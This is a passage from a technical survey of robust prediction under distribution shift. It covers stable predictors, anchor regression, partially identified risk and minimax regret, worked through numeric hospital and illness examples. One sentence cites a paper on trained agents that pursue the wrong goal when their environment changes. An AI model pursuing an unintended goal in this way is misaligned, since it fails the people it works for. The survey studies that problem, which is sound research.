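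If a file has no flag, the decision was right, so Y = W and the researcher can predict perfectly. For a flagged file, let q be the probability that the researcher gives to the decision having been right. The Brier score is (1 − q)² if it was right and q² if it was wrong. A share α/2 of all files are right and flagged, and a share 1 − α are wrong and flagged, so the risk is

(α/2)(1 − q)² + (1 − α)q²

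The interventional predictor treats prescriptions as unrelated to infection, which makes them right half the time. A quarter of all files would then be flagged with a right prescription and half would be flagged with a wrong one, so q = 1/3. The predictor's risk is (1 + α)/9, which reaches 2/9, or about 0.222, when doctors are always right.

The risk is the same in every hospital when (1 − q)²/2 = q². This gives q = √2 − 1, about 0.414, and a risk of 3 − 2√2, about 0.172. The same q is optimal when α = 2 − √2, about 0.586, the least favourable value that Subbaswamy and colleagues report, so no rule can have a lower worst-case risk.

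| Share of correct decisions, α | Lowest achievable risk | Ignoring both features | Interventional predictor | Minimax predictor | Predictor fitted where α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.172 | 0.184 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.172 | 0.173 |
| 0.586 | 0.172 | 0.250 | 0.176 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.172 | 0.163 |

Neither feature has a stable relation to infection, so the only level 1 predictor ignores both and always predicts ½. Its risk is constant, but its worst-case risk is the highest in the table, so constant risk does not guarantee a good worst case.

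The last column shows an ordinary unstable predictor, fitted on both features at a training hospital with α = 0.6. It has q = 3/7 and a worst-case risk of 0.184, which is lower than that of either the interventional predictor or the level 1 predictor, even though the shift set allows every prescribing policy. The risk is this low because the training hospital happens to be near the least favourable environment. With α = 0.9 in training, the fitted rule has q = 0.82 and a worst-case risk of 0.67.

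When α = 0.5, prescriptions are unrelated to infection, and the interventional predictor's risk of 0.167 is the lowest achievable. But a change in prescribing policy also changes which files the auditors flag, and the predictor uses the flag. The redrawing argument therefore fails, because it requires turning W into noise while leaving everything else unchanged.

The minimax predictor's advantage is confined to the worst case. Suppose the chance of a correct decision is uniform between 0 and 1, both for infected and for uninfected patients. Then α averages ½, and the interventional predictor has the lower average risk, 0.167 compared with 0.172. Its average risk is lower whenever α averages less than about 0.544.

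### The choice of loss and the hypothetical environment

The least favourable environment also depends on the loss. Under the log loss, the rule with the same risk in every hospital satisfies ½ log q = log(1 − q), so q ≈ 0.382. This rule is optimal when α ≈ 0.553, not 0.586.

| Rule | q | Worst Brier score | Worst log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.549 |
| Minimax for log loss | 0.382 | 0.191 | 0.481 |
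| Minimax for Brier score | 0.414 | 0.172 | 0.535 |

A developer who wants the minimax predictor must therefore choose a loss before training. This choice mattered less in the level 1 cases of the previous section, because when the unstable features are pure noise, the stable distribution is the best basis for prediction under any loss.

Subbaswamy and colleagues classify the minimax rule as a level 3 predictor because it models how the data would have looked if W had followed the mechanism of the least favourable environment. They conclude that researchers should work more on counterfactual methods, since interventional ones are not minimax in general. However, this use of "stable" is very broad, since the same reasoning makes any rule that is optimal in one fixed environment of the shift set a level 3 predictor, including (C + S)/2, which is optimal at k = 1. The minimax guarantee comes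 from the choice of environment.

To find that environment, they propose an algorithm that alternates between reweighting the training cases to imitate the mechanism for W under which the current predictor does worst and improving the predictor on the reweighted cases. This works only if the training data contain every combination of W and its causes that can occur after deployment. They also warn that such algorithms often have trouble converging.

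### Choosing among stable features

*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* examines which stable features an interventional predictor should use. The paper separates mutable features, whose mechanisms can change, from stable ones. Each subset of the stable features gives one predictor, which conditions on that subset and intervenes on the mutable features.

The researchers give a condition under which using all the stable features is the best choice. The condition is that the outcome has no direct arrow to any feature downstream of the mutable features it directly affects. The interventional distribution then reduces to an ordinary conditional one, and the redrawing argument applies. In the audit example the condition fails, because infection affects the flag both directly and through the prescription.

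When the condition fails, using less information can be safer. The following example uses the parameters of the paper's counterexample. A disease affects one patient in 1,000. Hospitals use two test kits, one that is right 99.9% of the time and one that gives random results, and the policy on who gets which kit can change. The predictor that uses both the kit and the result gives a probability of ½ after a positive result from the good kit, almost zero after a negative one, and 0.001 after any result from the bad kit. Under the worst policy for this predictor, every healthy patient gets the good kit and every ill patient gets the bad one. The few positive results from the good kit are then all false alarms, and every ill patient gets a predicted probability of only 0.001. The expected squared error is 0.00125, compared with 0.00100 for a predictor that ignores the tests and always predicts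 0.001.

To find the best subset, the researchers estimate the worst-case risk of each one. They prove that in the worst environment each mutable feature is a fixed function of its causes, because choosing its value at random can't do more damage than always using the most harmful value. They can then use a neural network to search for that function. They also group subsets that must share the same worst-case risk, so they need to test only one from each group.

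The researchers tested the method on 757 people from an Alzheimer's disease study, predicting a questionnaire score for everyday functioning from brain region volumes, demographic data and a genetic marker. Seven age groups served as environments, with four used for training and three for testing in each of three random splits. Grouping cut the number of subsets from about 34 million to 25,307 and the estimated computing time from 6.4 years to 42 hours. The chosen subset's largest mean squared error across the test groups was 0.890, compared with 1.069 for the subset with the lowest validation error and 1.399 for an ordinary model that used all features. Subsets with lower validation error tended to have higher worst-case error. The evidence is limited because the smallest age group had only 27 people and the researchers had to learn the causal graph from data.

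The method compares only stable predictors of this interventional type. In the audit example, it would select the predictor with a worst case of 0.222 over the one with 0.250, and would not evaluate the rule that achieves 0.172.

### What survives of the general claim

The claim that stable predictors are minimax is safest at level 1. It holds there if the outcome keeps its distribution given the stable features and the shift set includes environments in which the remaining features are pure noise. It does not require constant risk or an unlimited loss. For interventional predictors, the claim needs a separate check, such as showing that the predictor has constant risk and that no rule has lower risk in some environment. The predictor (C + T − S)/2 passes this check because its risk of 0.5 is the lowest achievable at k = 0, but the interventional predictor in the audit example does not. If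 the outcome's own mechanism can change, the direct causes may be the wrong features to rely on, as with the new strain.

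## Bounded shifts and the crossover interval

A developer can sometimes rule out the null environment. If the next hospital uses a similar laboratory, its test will still reflect the illness, perhaps more weakly or strongly than in training. The shift set then covers only a range of strengths around k = 1, and the arguments for the stable predictor no longer apply. Which predictor does better depends on how far k can move and in which direction.

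### Where the unstable predictor wins

The *crossover interval* is the range of shifts within which the unstable predictor has lower risk than the stable one. In the illness example the stable predictor's risk is always 1, so the interval contains the strengths for which

k²/2 − 3k/2 + 3/2 < 1, or k² − 3k + 1 < 0

The two sides are equal at k = (3 ± √5)/2, so (C + S)/2 beats C when k lies between 0.382 and 2.618. The unstable predictor therefore stays better until k falls by 0.618 or rises by 1.618 from its training value of 1. A developer who knows only that k may change by 1 can't tell which predictor will do better, because the unstable predictor has half the stable one's risk at k = 2 and one and a half times its risk at k = 0.

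The asymmetry arises because a stronger link makes S more informative, which helps offset weights that no longer fit, whereas a weaker one makes S less informative.

The interval also depends on the strength in training. If the training hospital has strength m, the best rule for that hospital is (C + mS)/(1 + m²). Setting its risk equal to 1 gives a quadratic equation whose solutions have sum 2m + 1/m and product (m² + 1)/2.

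| Training strength m | Crossover interval | Tolerated fall | Tolerated rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.225 to 2.775 | 55% | 455% |
| 1 | 0.382 to 2.618 | 62% | 162% |
| 2 | 0.649 to 3.851 | 68% | 93% |
| 5 | 1.493 to 8.707 | 70% | 74% |

In this model, using the unstable predictor always beats C when the link's strength rises or falls by half its training value. If the link disappears completely (k = 0), no rule beats C.

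The plotted example from Subbaswamy and colleagues mentioned earlier has a different causal graph and shows such an interval around a training strength of 5. They suggest that such plots can help developers decide which relations to exclude, because an edge's strength can be estimated from data. But the training data give only the current strength, and how much it may change depends on hospitals and their policies.

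### The best predictor for a bounded shift

Suppose the developer is confident that k will stay within a distance r of 1. Comparing only C and (C + S)/2 is then too narrow, because neither rule was designed for this set of shifts. As in the previous section, we can look for the minimax predictor by finding the least favourable environment. The lowest achievable risk at strength k is 1/(1 + k²), so for r below 1 the least favourable strength is the weakest one allowed, k = 1 − r. The candidate for the minimax predictor is the rule that is optimal at that strength.

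No rule can have a worst-case risk below 1/(1 + (1 − r)²), because none does better at k = 1 − r. It remains to check that the candidate's risk is no higher elsewhere. As a function of k, its risk is a parabola that opens upwards, so its maximum over the range lies at one of the two ends. At the upper end, k = 1 + r, the risk is lower than at the lower end by

4r(1 − r)[1 − 2r(1 − r)] / (1 + (1 − r)²)²

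This is positive for every r between 0 and 1, so the candidate is minimax. At r = 1 the range reaches the null environment and the candidate becomes C.

| Distance r | Minimax predictor | Its worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of (C + S)/2 | Worst-case risk of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.64C + 0.48S | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8C + 0.4S | 0.80 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94C + 0.24S | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1 |
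| 1 | C | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | C | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |

For every r between 0 and 1, another predictor does better than either of the original two. When r is 0.75, for instance, the fitted rule has a higher worst-case risk than C, but the developer does best by keeping the test at about half its original weight rather than dropping it.

This protection adds little risk in training. At k = 1, the rule for r = 0.5 has a risk of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for the fitted rule. The rule for r = 0.5 also leaves some margin if the developer has underestimated the shift. It is 0.8C + 0.4S, the same rule a developer would fit at a hospital with k = 0.5, so the earlier table gives its crossover interval. It still beats C when k has fallen to 0.23.

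Knowing the direction of change can matter more than knowing its size. As with the earlier pairs of hospitals, (C + S)/2 is minimax if the link can only strengthen, from 1 up to 2, and C is minimax if it can only weaken, from 1 down to 0.

### Anchor regression

These calculations require the example's equations. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a method for estimating a similar compromise from data. They argue that real shifts are rarely arbitrarily large, so a causal predictor, which guards against shifts of any size, can be needlessly inaccurate.

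The method starts from a variable, such as the hospital, season or laboratory batch, that explains some of the differences within the training data. This variable, the *anchor*, may influence the features, the outcome and any hidden causes, but none of them may influence it. The developer needs to record it only for the training data.

Now take any candidate linear predictor and compute its average error in each hospital. If it underestimates severity in one hospital and overestimates it in another, its predictions depend on something that differs between them. Anchor regression penalizes such differences. It chooses the weights that minimize

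average variance of the errors within hospitals + γ × average squared mean error of the hospitals

The number γ (gamma) sets how heavily the mean errors count. With γ = 1, the two parts add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is least squares. A larger γ pushes the predictor towards having the same average error everywhere.

Equivalently, one can centre all variables at zero, multiply each hospital's averages by √γ, leave the patients' deviations from those averages unchanged, and run ordinary least squares on the result. The rescaled data resemble training data with larger differences between hospitals. In an earlier variant of the illness example, each hospital adds its own constant to the test result. When that constant has variance 1 across hospitals, least squares gives the cause a weight of 2/3 and the test a weight of 1/3. Anchor regression with γ = 8 gives them weights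 of 0.9 and 0.1, as least squares would if the variance were 8.

### Why the penalty equals a worst case

The main theorem states that the penalized loss of any linear predictor equals its worst-case risk over a bounded set of mean shifts. An example from the paper shows why. The anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, H is a hidden cause, and

X = A + H + noise  
Y = X + 2H + noise

where H and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. The error of the predictor bX is

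Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b) × noise in X + noise in Y

A is constant within each group, so the within-group variance of the error is W = (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1. The mean error is 1 − b in one group and b − 1 in the other, so the anchor loss is W + γ(1 − b)².

Suppose an outside force shifts the mean of X by t in a new environment. Then t replaces A in the equations, and the risk becomes W + t²(1 − b)². If t² is at most γ, the largest possible risk is W + γ(1 − b)², which is the anchor loss. Minimizing the anchor loss therefore minimizes the worst-case risk over all shifts between −√γ and √γ. Here the minimum is at b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ).

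These formulas give the following risks. With γ = 0, the method ignores all differences between the groups' averages. The last column is the limit as γ goes to infinity, which here is the causal predictor.

| Mean shift t | γ = 0, b = 2 | Least squares (γ = 1), b = 1.67 | γ = 5, b = 1.29 | Very large γ, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1 (training) | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
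| 1.8 | 6.24 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5 |
| 2.24 | 8.00 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5 |
| 4 | 19.00 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5 |

The predictor with γ = 5 is minimax for shifts up to √5, about 2.24, and has a worst-case risk of 4.43 over that range. In this example, a predictor with parameter γ does better than the causal one when |t| is below √(2γ + 2) and does worse above it. This threshold is 3.46 for γ = 5 and 2 for least squares. Unlike the change in k, a mean shift has the same effect in both directions.

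With several features, the training data determine the shape of the shift set, and γ only scales it. A shift is in the set if, for every weighted sum of the variables that the anchor affects directly, the shift's squared effect on that sum is at most γ times the average squared effect of the training shifts. The set therefore excludes any shift in a direction in which the training hospitals never differed, however large γ is.

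### The two ends of the scale

Least squares is minimax for shifts about as large as those in training, so an ordinary fitted predictor already has some protection if its training data come from varied environments. As γ grows without limit, anchor regression approaches instrumental variables regression, which uses only the variation in X that comes from the anchor. If the anchor is a valid instrument and varies enough, the result is the causal effect.

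Anchor regression also works when the anchor affects the outcome directly, but as γ grows, it then approaches a different predictor. In the earlier example, the new strain of the illness raises Y by an amount d and leaves testing practice unchanged. If d has variance 1 across the training hospitals, anchor regression gives the test a weight of (1 + γ)/(2 + γ) and the cause the remainder. As γ grows, the method approaches S alone, which is the minimax linear rule for unlimited changes in d. The predictor based on the direct cause, C, would be the wrong target. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show the same when a hidden cause shifts. In their example, the true effect of X on Y predicts worse than least squares or anchor regression with γ = 5 at every size of shift.

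Anchor regression with a large γ can also miss the causal effect because the environments vary too little. In one linear example in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026), the anchor is an indicator for two environments, and the estimates do not reach the causal coefficients even as γ goes to infinity. When there are more features than differences between environments, many predictors can each have equal mean errors across all environments, and anchor regression converges to the one that is most accurate in training. This is a failure if the goal is to estimate causal effects, but it can improve prediction as long as future shifts resemble past ones.

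A causal predictor can also be preferable without strong shifts. A later version of *Anchor regression* adds that the causal coefficients are optimal if every environment sets all the outcome's direct causes and effects from outside, even if these interventions are mild. In the illness example, too, cutting a link (k = 0) mattered more than the size of any shift.

### Knowing the kind and size of the shift

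The main objection to any bounded guarantee is that the developer has to know the bound. Rothenhäusler and colleagues acknowledge that if the shift set is too small, the predictor usually fails when conditions change, and if it is too large, the predictor gives up accuracy unnecessarily.

The kind of shift also matters, because anchor regression guards against shifts in averages, while k changes a slope. Suppose the training hospitals have different values of k, as in the original illness example. All the variables have mean 0 in every hospital, so every linear predictor has a mean error of 0 everywhere and the anchor penalty vanishes. Anchor regression then returns the pooled least-squares fit for every γ, even though the hospitals differ in the relation that may change.

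Another bounded shift changes the weights differently. If future hospitals may measure each feature with extra random error, the minimax linear predictor is ridge regression, which penalizes the squared weights. In the illness example, if the extra error on each feature has variance up to 1 and k stays at 1, the best rule is 0.29C + 0.43S. The best rule for k within 0.5 of its training value was 0.8C + 0.4S. Ridge regression mainly reduces the weight on C, while the other rule relies on C more heavily. A developer who picks a robust method without knowing what may change could therefore adjust the wrong weights.

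Even for mean shifts, a single γ may fit badly when large shifts are rare. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example in which 90% of the training data come from environments that shift one feature by 1, and 10% come from environments that shift another feature by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for each feature. To cover a shift of 3 in the second feature, whose square is 9, γ must be at least 10. But the shift set then also allows a shift of 3 in the first feature, which never shifted by more than 1 in training.

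Londschien's remedy replaces the average squared mean error with its average over the worst share α of the environments. In the example, α = 0.1 covers the rare shifts with γ = 1. His equations imply these risks:

| Method | Risk in the common environments | Risk in the rare environments |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| Worst-tenth version, γ = 1 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

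The new version beats anchor regression with γ = 10 in both kinds of environment, although least squares remains better in the common ones. The gain depends on the unusual pattern of shifts. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, changing α has the same effect as changing γ, and the new version only makes the estimates noisier.

Londschien also applied the method to New York taxi fares, training on about 6 million trips from July 2019, with 261 pickup zones as environments, and testing on 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Reducing α and γ together lowered the average error in the worst tenth of zones while the overall average stayed similar. This held for a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network. The developer still has to choose α and γ, and small environments limit the choice. With 20 cases in each environment, chance differences between the environments'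 averages keep the effective γ at or below about 20, whatever value the developer sets.

A developer could use the data to choose γ by leaving out each hospital in turn, fitting the predictor on the others, and picking the value that works best on the hospitals left out. But with many hospitals, the lowest average error in this test will tend to occur near γ = 1, because least squares already minimizes the average error over hospitals like those in training. Picking γ by the worst left-out hospital gives more protection, but only against shifts up to the size of those already seen. To choose γ for larger shifts, the developer needs outside knowledge. For normal data, γ = 3.84 corresponds to the 95th percentile of risk across environments like those in training.

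The largest application so far suggests that the method helps most when the shift is large. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) used records of 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China to predict circulatory failure, kidney injury and two related blood values. Most of the analyses used three unusual databases only for testing, including one from a children's hospital and one limited to patients with a suspected infection. Anchor regression and a version based on decision trees improved predictions in new databases, especially the most dissimilar ones, though the theory offers no comparable guarantee for the tree version. The study also found that with enough patients from the new hospital, refitting the external model works better than using it unchanged,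 and that with still more local data, the external data add nothing. A developer who can wait for such data has less need to guess γ.

### Shifts in new directions

Choosing γ well does not help if the next environment shifts a feature that never shifted in training. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask what the best predictor is in that case. They consider linear models in which hidden causes may link the features and the outcome, and environments add shifts to the features. Training shifts in a feature help separate its causal effect from the influence of hidden causes. Without such shifts, several causal effects are compatible with the same training data, and each implies a different worst-case risk. The worst-case risk is then only *partially identified*, which means the data narrow it down to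 a set of values.

A calculation with one feature shows the consequences. A developer has data from a single hospital, where X has mean 0 and variance 1 and least squares gives it a weight of 1. The true effect β of X on the outcome could be anything between −2 and 2, with hidden causes accounting for the difference. In the next hospital the mean of X shifts by t. Compared with the lowest risk in training, the predictor bX has an excess risk of

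(1 − b)² + t²(β − b)²

Kostin and colleagues propose taking the worst case over the unknown effect as well as over the shift. For a positive b, the worst β is −2, so the second term becomes t²(2 + b)².

| Largest shift t | b = 1 (least squares) | b = 0.4 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 6.12 | 5.00 |

The best weight is 0.4 when the shift is at most 0.5, and it falls to 0 once t² reaches 0.5. Anchor regression gives a weight of 1 for every γ, because there are no differences between hospitals to penalize. A predictor with b = β would have constant risk, but β cannot be identified from the data.

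The general theorem has the same structure. It separates shift directions seen in training from new ones. The lowest achievable worst-case risk levels off as shifts in the familiar directions grow, but it keeps growing in proportion to the squared size of shifts in new directions. Once the new shifts are large enough, the best predictor gives no weight to the new directions. When they are smaller, it can keep some of the weight that least squares would give. Anchor regression with the right γ is close to optimal when new shifts are very small, but least squares may not be, because its worst-case risk can keep growing with the familiar shifts. When new shifts are large, the worst-case risk of both methods usually grows faster than necessary.

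For the guarantee to hold, the developer must supply an upper limit on the size of the causal effects, such as the 2 in the example, because without one the worst-case risk can be infinite. A limit that is much too high makes the predictor discard useful features. The developer must also supply a limit on the new shifts, so the method assumes a maximum size for them instead of assuming that they do not occur.

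Kostin and colleagues tested the approach on measurements of gene activity in single cells. From a dataset covering 622 genes, they selected 28 that were active without intervention. Each served in turn as the outcome, with the three genes most strongly correlated with it as features. For each outcome they made three training sets, each combining undisturbed cells with cells in which a different feature gene had been switched off. They tested every fitted predictor on four mixtures of cells, with different shares from experiments on the other two feature genes. That makes 12 combinations of training and test data for each outcome and 336 in total.

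When the test cells contained only the intervention seen in training, anchor regression and a related method had the lowest error. Once some cells came from other interventions, both did worse than least squares. The new predictor outperformed all three in these mixtures, and its advantage grew with the share of unfamiliar interventions. Its error also rose much less as the test cells moved further from normal.

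The experiment suits the new method because each training set contained an intervention on only one of three features. The results are averages over the 28 outcomes, so they do not show that the ranking holds for every gene. Still, anchor regression was the better choice in one case, and ordinary least squares beat it in another. The two cases differ only in whether the training data already contained the kind of shift that came later.

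## Regret: comparison with the best predictor for each environment

A mean squared error of 1 is the best anyone can achieve at a hospital where the test carries no information, but it is a poor result at a hospital where the test is accurate. Worst-case risk treats the two results as equally good. *Regret* separates them by subtracting the error that even the best predictor for the environment would make:

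regret of g in e = R(g, e) − R(oracle predictor for e, e)

The *minimax regret* criterion selects the predictor whose largest regret in the shift set is as small as possible.

### Savage's ladder

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this version of Wald's minimax rule in 1951. He considered the original version, which uses only losses, untenable in statistics because it can make relevant evidence worthless. In one of his examples, a person owns a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder brings a loss of 1 whether or not the old one is defective. Using the old one brings a loss of 10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound.

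Buying a new ladder limits the loss to 1. Suppose a free test of the old ladder is right 95% of the time. If the ladder is defective, someone who follows the test loses 1 with probability 0.95 and 10 with probability 0.05, for an average loss of 1.45. This is more than 1, so the original rule still requires a new ladder, whatever the test shows. A more accurate test would not change this, because any chance of using a defective ladder raises the worst-case loss above 1.

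Following the test, however, has a lower worst-case regret than always buying a new ladder. If the ladder is defective, the best action is to buy a new one, which costs 1, so using the old one has a regret of 9. If the ladder is sound, the best action is to use it, which gains 1, so buying a new one has a regret of 2. Always buying a new ladder therefore has a worst-case regret of 2. Following the test has an expected regret of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 if it is sound, so its worst case is 0.45.

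The illness example has the same structure. If the shift set includes k = 0, a developer who uses minimax risk will discard the test result S, no matter how informative S is at the other hospitals.

### The cost of stability

In the illness example, the lowest achievable risk at strength k, which is the oracle predictor's risk, is 1/(1 + k²). The stable predictor's risk is always 1, so its regret is

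1 − 1/(1 + k²) = k²/(1 + k²)

This is 0 at k = 0, 0.5 at k = 1 and 0.99 at k = 10. It is also 0.99 at k = −10, because the oracle is chosen for that environment and can correct for the test's reversed readings.

Subbaswamy and colleagues use regret in this sense in their 2019 paper. Their Lemma 7 concerns linear normal models with a single unstable edge that the oracle can exploit. As the strength of the edge grows in either direction, the oracle's risk tends to zero. The stable predictor's risk stays constant, so its regret grows towards that constant as the relation it discards becomes more informative.

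In the example, dividing the test result by k gives S/k = Y + M/k. The error M/k shrinks as k grows, so a very strong link reveals the outcome almost exactly. The lemma, whose proof the paper only sketches, requires the feature to respond to the outcome itself. In the chest X-ray example, even a perfect link between department and image style would reveal only the department, not whether the patient has pneumonia, so the oracle's risk would level off above zero.

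### One shift set, two verdicts

Within a single environment, regret and risk rank any two predictors the same way, because the oracle's risk cancels when we subtract one regret from the other. The crossover interval is therefore the same under both. Worst-case regret and worst-case risk can rank the predictors differently, because a predictor's largest risk and its largest regret may occur in different environments.

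Suppose k can take any value from 0 to 2. The table gives the regret of the two original predictors and of a compromise, 0.71C + 0.26S, which is approximately the linear rule with the smallest worst-case regret over this range.

| Strength k | Oracle's risk | Regret of C | Regret of (C + S)/2 | Regret of 0.71C + 0.26S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
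| 1 (training) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The stable predictor has the lower worst-case risk (1, against 1.5 for the fitted rule), but the fitted rule has the lower worst-case regret (0.5, against 0.8). The fitted rule's risk and regret are both highest at k = 0. The stable predictor's risk is the same at every k, but its regret is highest at k = 2, where it does not use a very good test.

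The compromise has a far lower worst-case regret than either of them, and its worst-case risk is 1.15. Least squares would give the same rule on data with 45% of cases from k = 0 and 55% from k = 2. The minimax risk predictor, C, is the least-squares fit to data from k = 0 alone.

Suppose k can move by up to r in either direction from its training value of 1. The fitted rule has lower worst-case risk than C until r reaches 0.62, and lower worst-case regret until r reaches about 1.18. Beyond that, C is better on both measures. When shifts are unlimited, C also has the lowest worst-case regret of all linear rules, because any weight on S makes the risk grow without limit and subtracting the oracle's risk removes at most 1.

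The choice between risk and regret makes no difference to averages. If someone assigns probabilities to the environments, then

expected regret of g = expected risk of g − expected risk of the oracle

The last term is the same for every g, so both averages rank predictors identically. For example, if k is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, the fitted rule beats C by 0.167 on both average risk and average regret. Subbaswamy and colleagues compare average regret with worst-case risk in their simulations, and any disagreement between those two measures comes from averaging rather than from using regret.

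### Noisy environments

In machine learning, the main argument for regret is that an environment can dominate worst-case risk simply because noise makes its outcome hard to predict, as Agarwal and Zhang (2022) point out in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*.

In the paper's example, the outcome is always 0.1 in one environment and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the other. The developer can predict either 0.3 in both environments or 0.6 in both.

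| Prediction | Risk, constant outcome | Risk, random outcome | Worst-case risk | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Worst-case risk is lower for 0.6 because it does slightly better in the random environment. But 0.25 of the risk there is the variance of the outcome, which no prediction can remove. Compared with 0.3, predicting 0.6 reduces risk by 0.03 in that environment and increases it by 0.21 in the other. Worst-case regret is lower for 0.3, which is closer overall to the two means, 0.1 and 0.5.

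With squared error, a predictor's risk is the variance of the outcome around its conditional mean, plus the average squared distance between the predictor and that mean. If the oracle can equal the conditional mean, its risk is just the variance, so regret is the average squared distance. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* that robust learning should minimize this distance in the worst case.

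The null environment in the illness example is noisy in this sense, since C and S together leave a variance of 1 unexplained at k = 0 but only 0.2 at k = 2. The argument that C is the minimax predictor relied on this environment, where nobody can predict well. Someone who thinks worst-case risk gives too much weight to noisy environments should also doubt that argument.

The choice of reference affects how predictors rank. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) compares regret with a score that subtracts the error of always predicting zero. In the illness example, that error is 2 at every hospital, so the score ranks predictors in the same order as risk.

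Regret does not remove every effect of noise, however. Londschien observes that when features are noisier in some environments than in others, the error this causes depends on the predictor, so subtracting a fixed reference cannot cancel it. Suppose the outcome has variance 1 and two clinics measure it with error variances of 1 and 9. The best weights on the measurement are then 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. Minimax risk gives a weight of 0.1, which is the best weight for the noisier clinic alone. Minimax regret gives 0.22, which is still closer to the noisier clinic's optimum because a given deviation from the best weight adds more error there.

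### Learning a predictor with low regret

Agarwal and Zhang also show how to minimize worst-case regret from data. The developer lists the possible future environments as ways of reweighting the training cases and fits the best predictor for each one. An algorithm then repeatedly gives more weight to environments where the current predictor has high regret and refits the predictor to the reweighted data. The solution is equivalent to an ordinary fit on some weighted mixture of the environments, like the mixture of k = 0 and k = 2 above.

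The guarantee assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that no kind of case becomes more than B times as common as in training. With n training cases, the learned predictor's worst-case regret then exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most order B/√n, with high probability. For squared error, if the average of any two allowed predictors is also allowed, the excess can shrink as fast as B/n when the lowest achievable value is near zero. A predictor trained to minimize worst-case risk generally cannot approach the lowest achievable worst-case risk faster than about 1/√n, because risk is harder to estimate than a difference in risk.

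The illness example meets neither assumption. Squared error has no upper limit, and with normal variables, a change in k can make some extreme cases arbitrarily more common. In practice, a developer could cap the loss and the weights.

Fitting a separate oracle for each environment is expensive when there are many. Hastings and colleagues avoid this step by training a second function, f, to detect errors in the predictor h. In each environment, f maximizes the average of

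2(Y − h(X)) f(X) − f(X)²

If f is flexible enough, the maximum is reached when f(X) equals the difference between the conditional mean and h(X). The maximum is then the average squared distance between the two, which is the regret. The predictor is trained to make the largest of these maxima small. In tests on synthetic data and celebrity photographs, the method ran faster than Agarwal and Zhang's and performed comparably.

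Freni and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret across the training environments also bounds the regret in every mixture of them. One predictor fitted to a mixture cannot beat a separate oracle for each part, so regret in the mixture is at most the weighted average of the regrets in the parts. However, a hospital with k = 1 or k = 3 is not a mixture of hospitals with k = 0 and k = 2. At k = 3, the compromise rule has a regret of 0.26, compared with a worst case of 0.15 for k between 0 and 2.

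If the distribution of the features stays the same, the guarantee also covers any environment whose conditional mean is a weighted average of those in the training environments, even if its outcomes are noisier. A similar guarantee for mean squared error needs a further assumption, such as equal noise in every environment, because extra noise alone can raise the error above its highest value in the training environments.

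More data from the same environment does not always reduce regret. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves this with two possible worlds that produce identical training data in calm periods but differ in a later crisis. Every learner then has a minimum excess risk, however large the sample, and this minimum falls only as data from the crisis arrive. Similarly, a developer who has data only from k = 1 and knows that the next hospital has either k = 0 or k = 2 cannot find a linear rule with a worst-case regret below 0.15.

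There is no such floor when one rule can be optimal in every environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers trained agents that may pursue the wrong goal when their environment changes. It proves that an agent's policy is nearly optimal under every possible shift if and only if it approximately minimizes worst-case expected regret. This equivalence requires a single policy that is optimal in all environments. In the illness example, no predictor is optimal in all environments, because the best weights depend on k, which the predictor does not observe.

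Regret can also be used to evaluate methods that minimize something else. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) bounds the excess loss in the shifted environment for two robust methods. One minimizes the worst-case loss within a fixed distance of the training data, and the other limits how fast the loss can rise with distance.

### Which predictors the oracle may use

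A predictor's regret depends on what else was available, so adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse a decision. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three predictors and two environments, in which they think worst-case risk arguably makes the better choice. Removing one predictor from their example shows the reversal. (The small number they leave unspecified is 0.01 here.)

| Predictor | Risk, environment 1 | Risk, environment 2 | Worst-case regret, all three available | Worst-case regret without f₁ |
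|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | – |
| f₂ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

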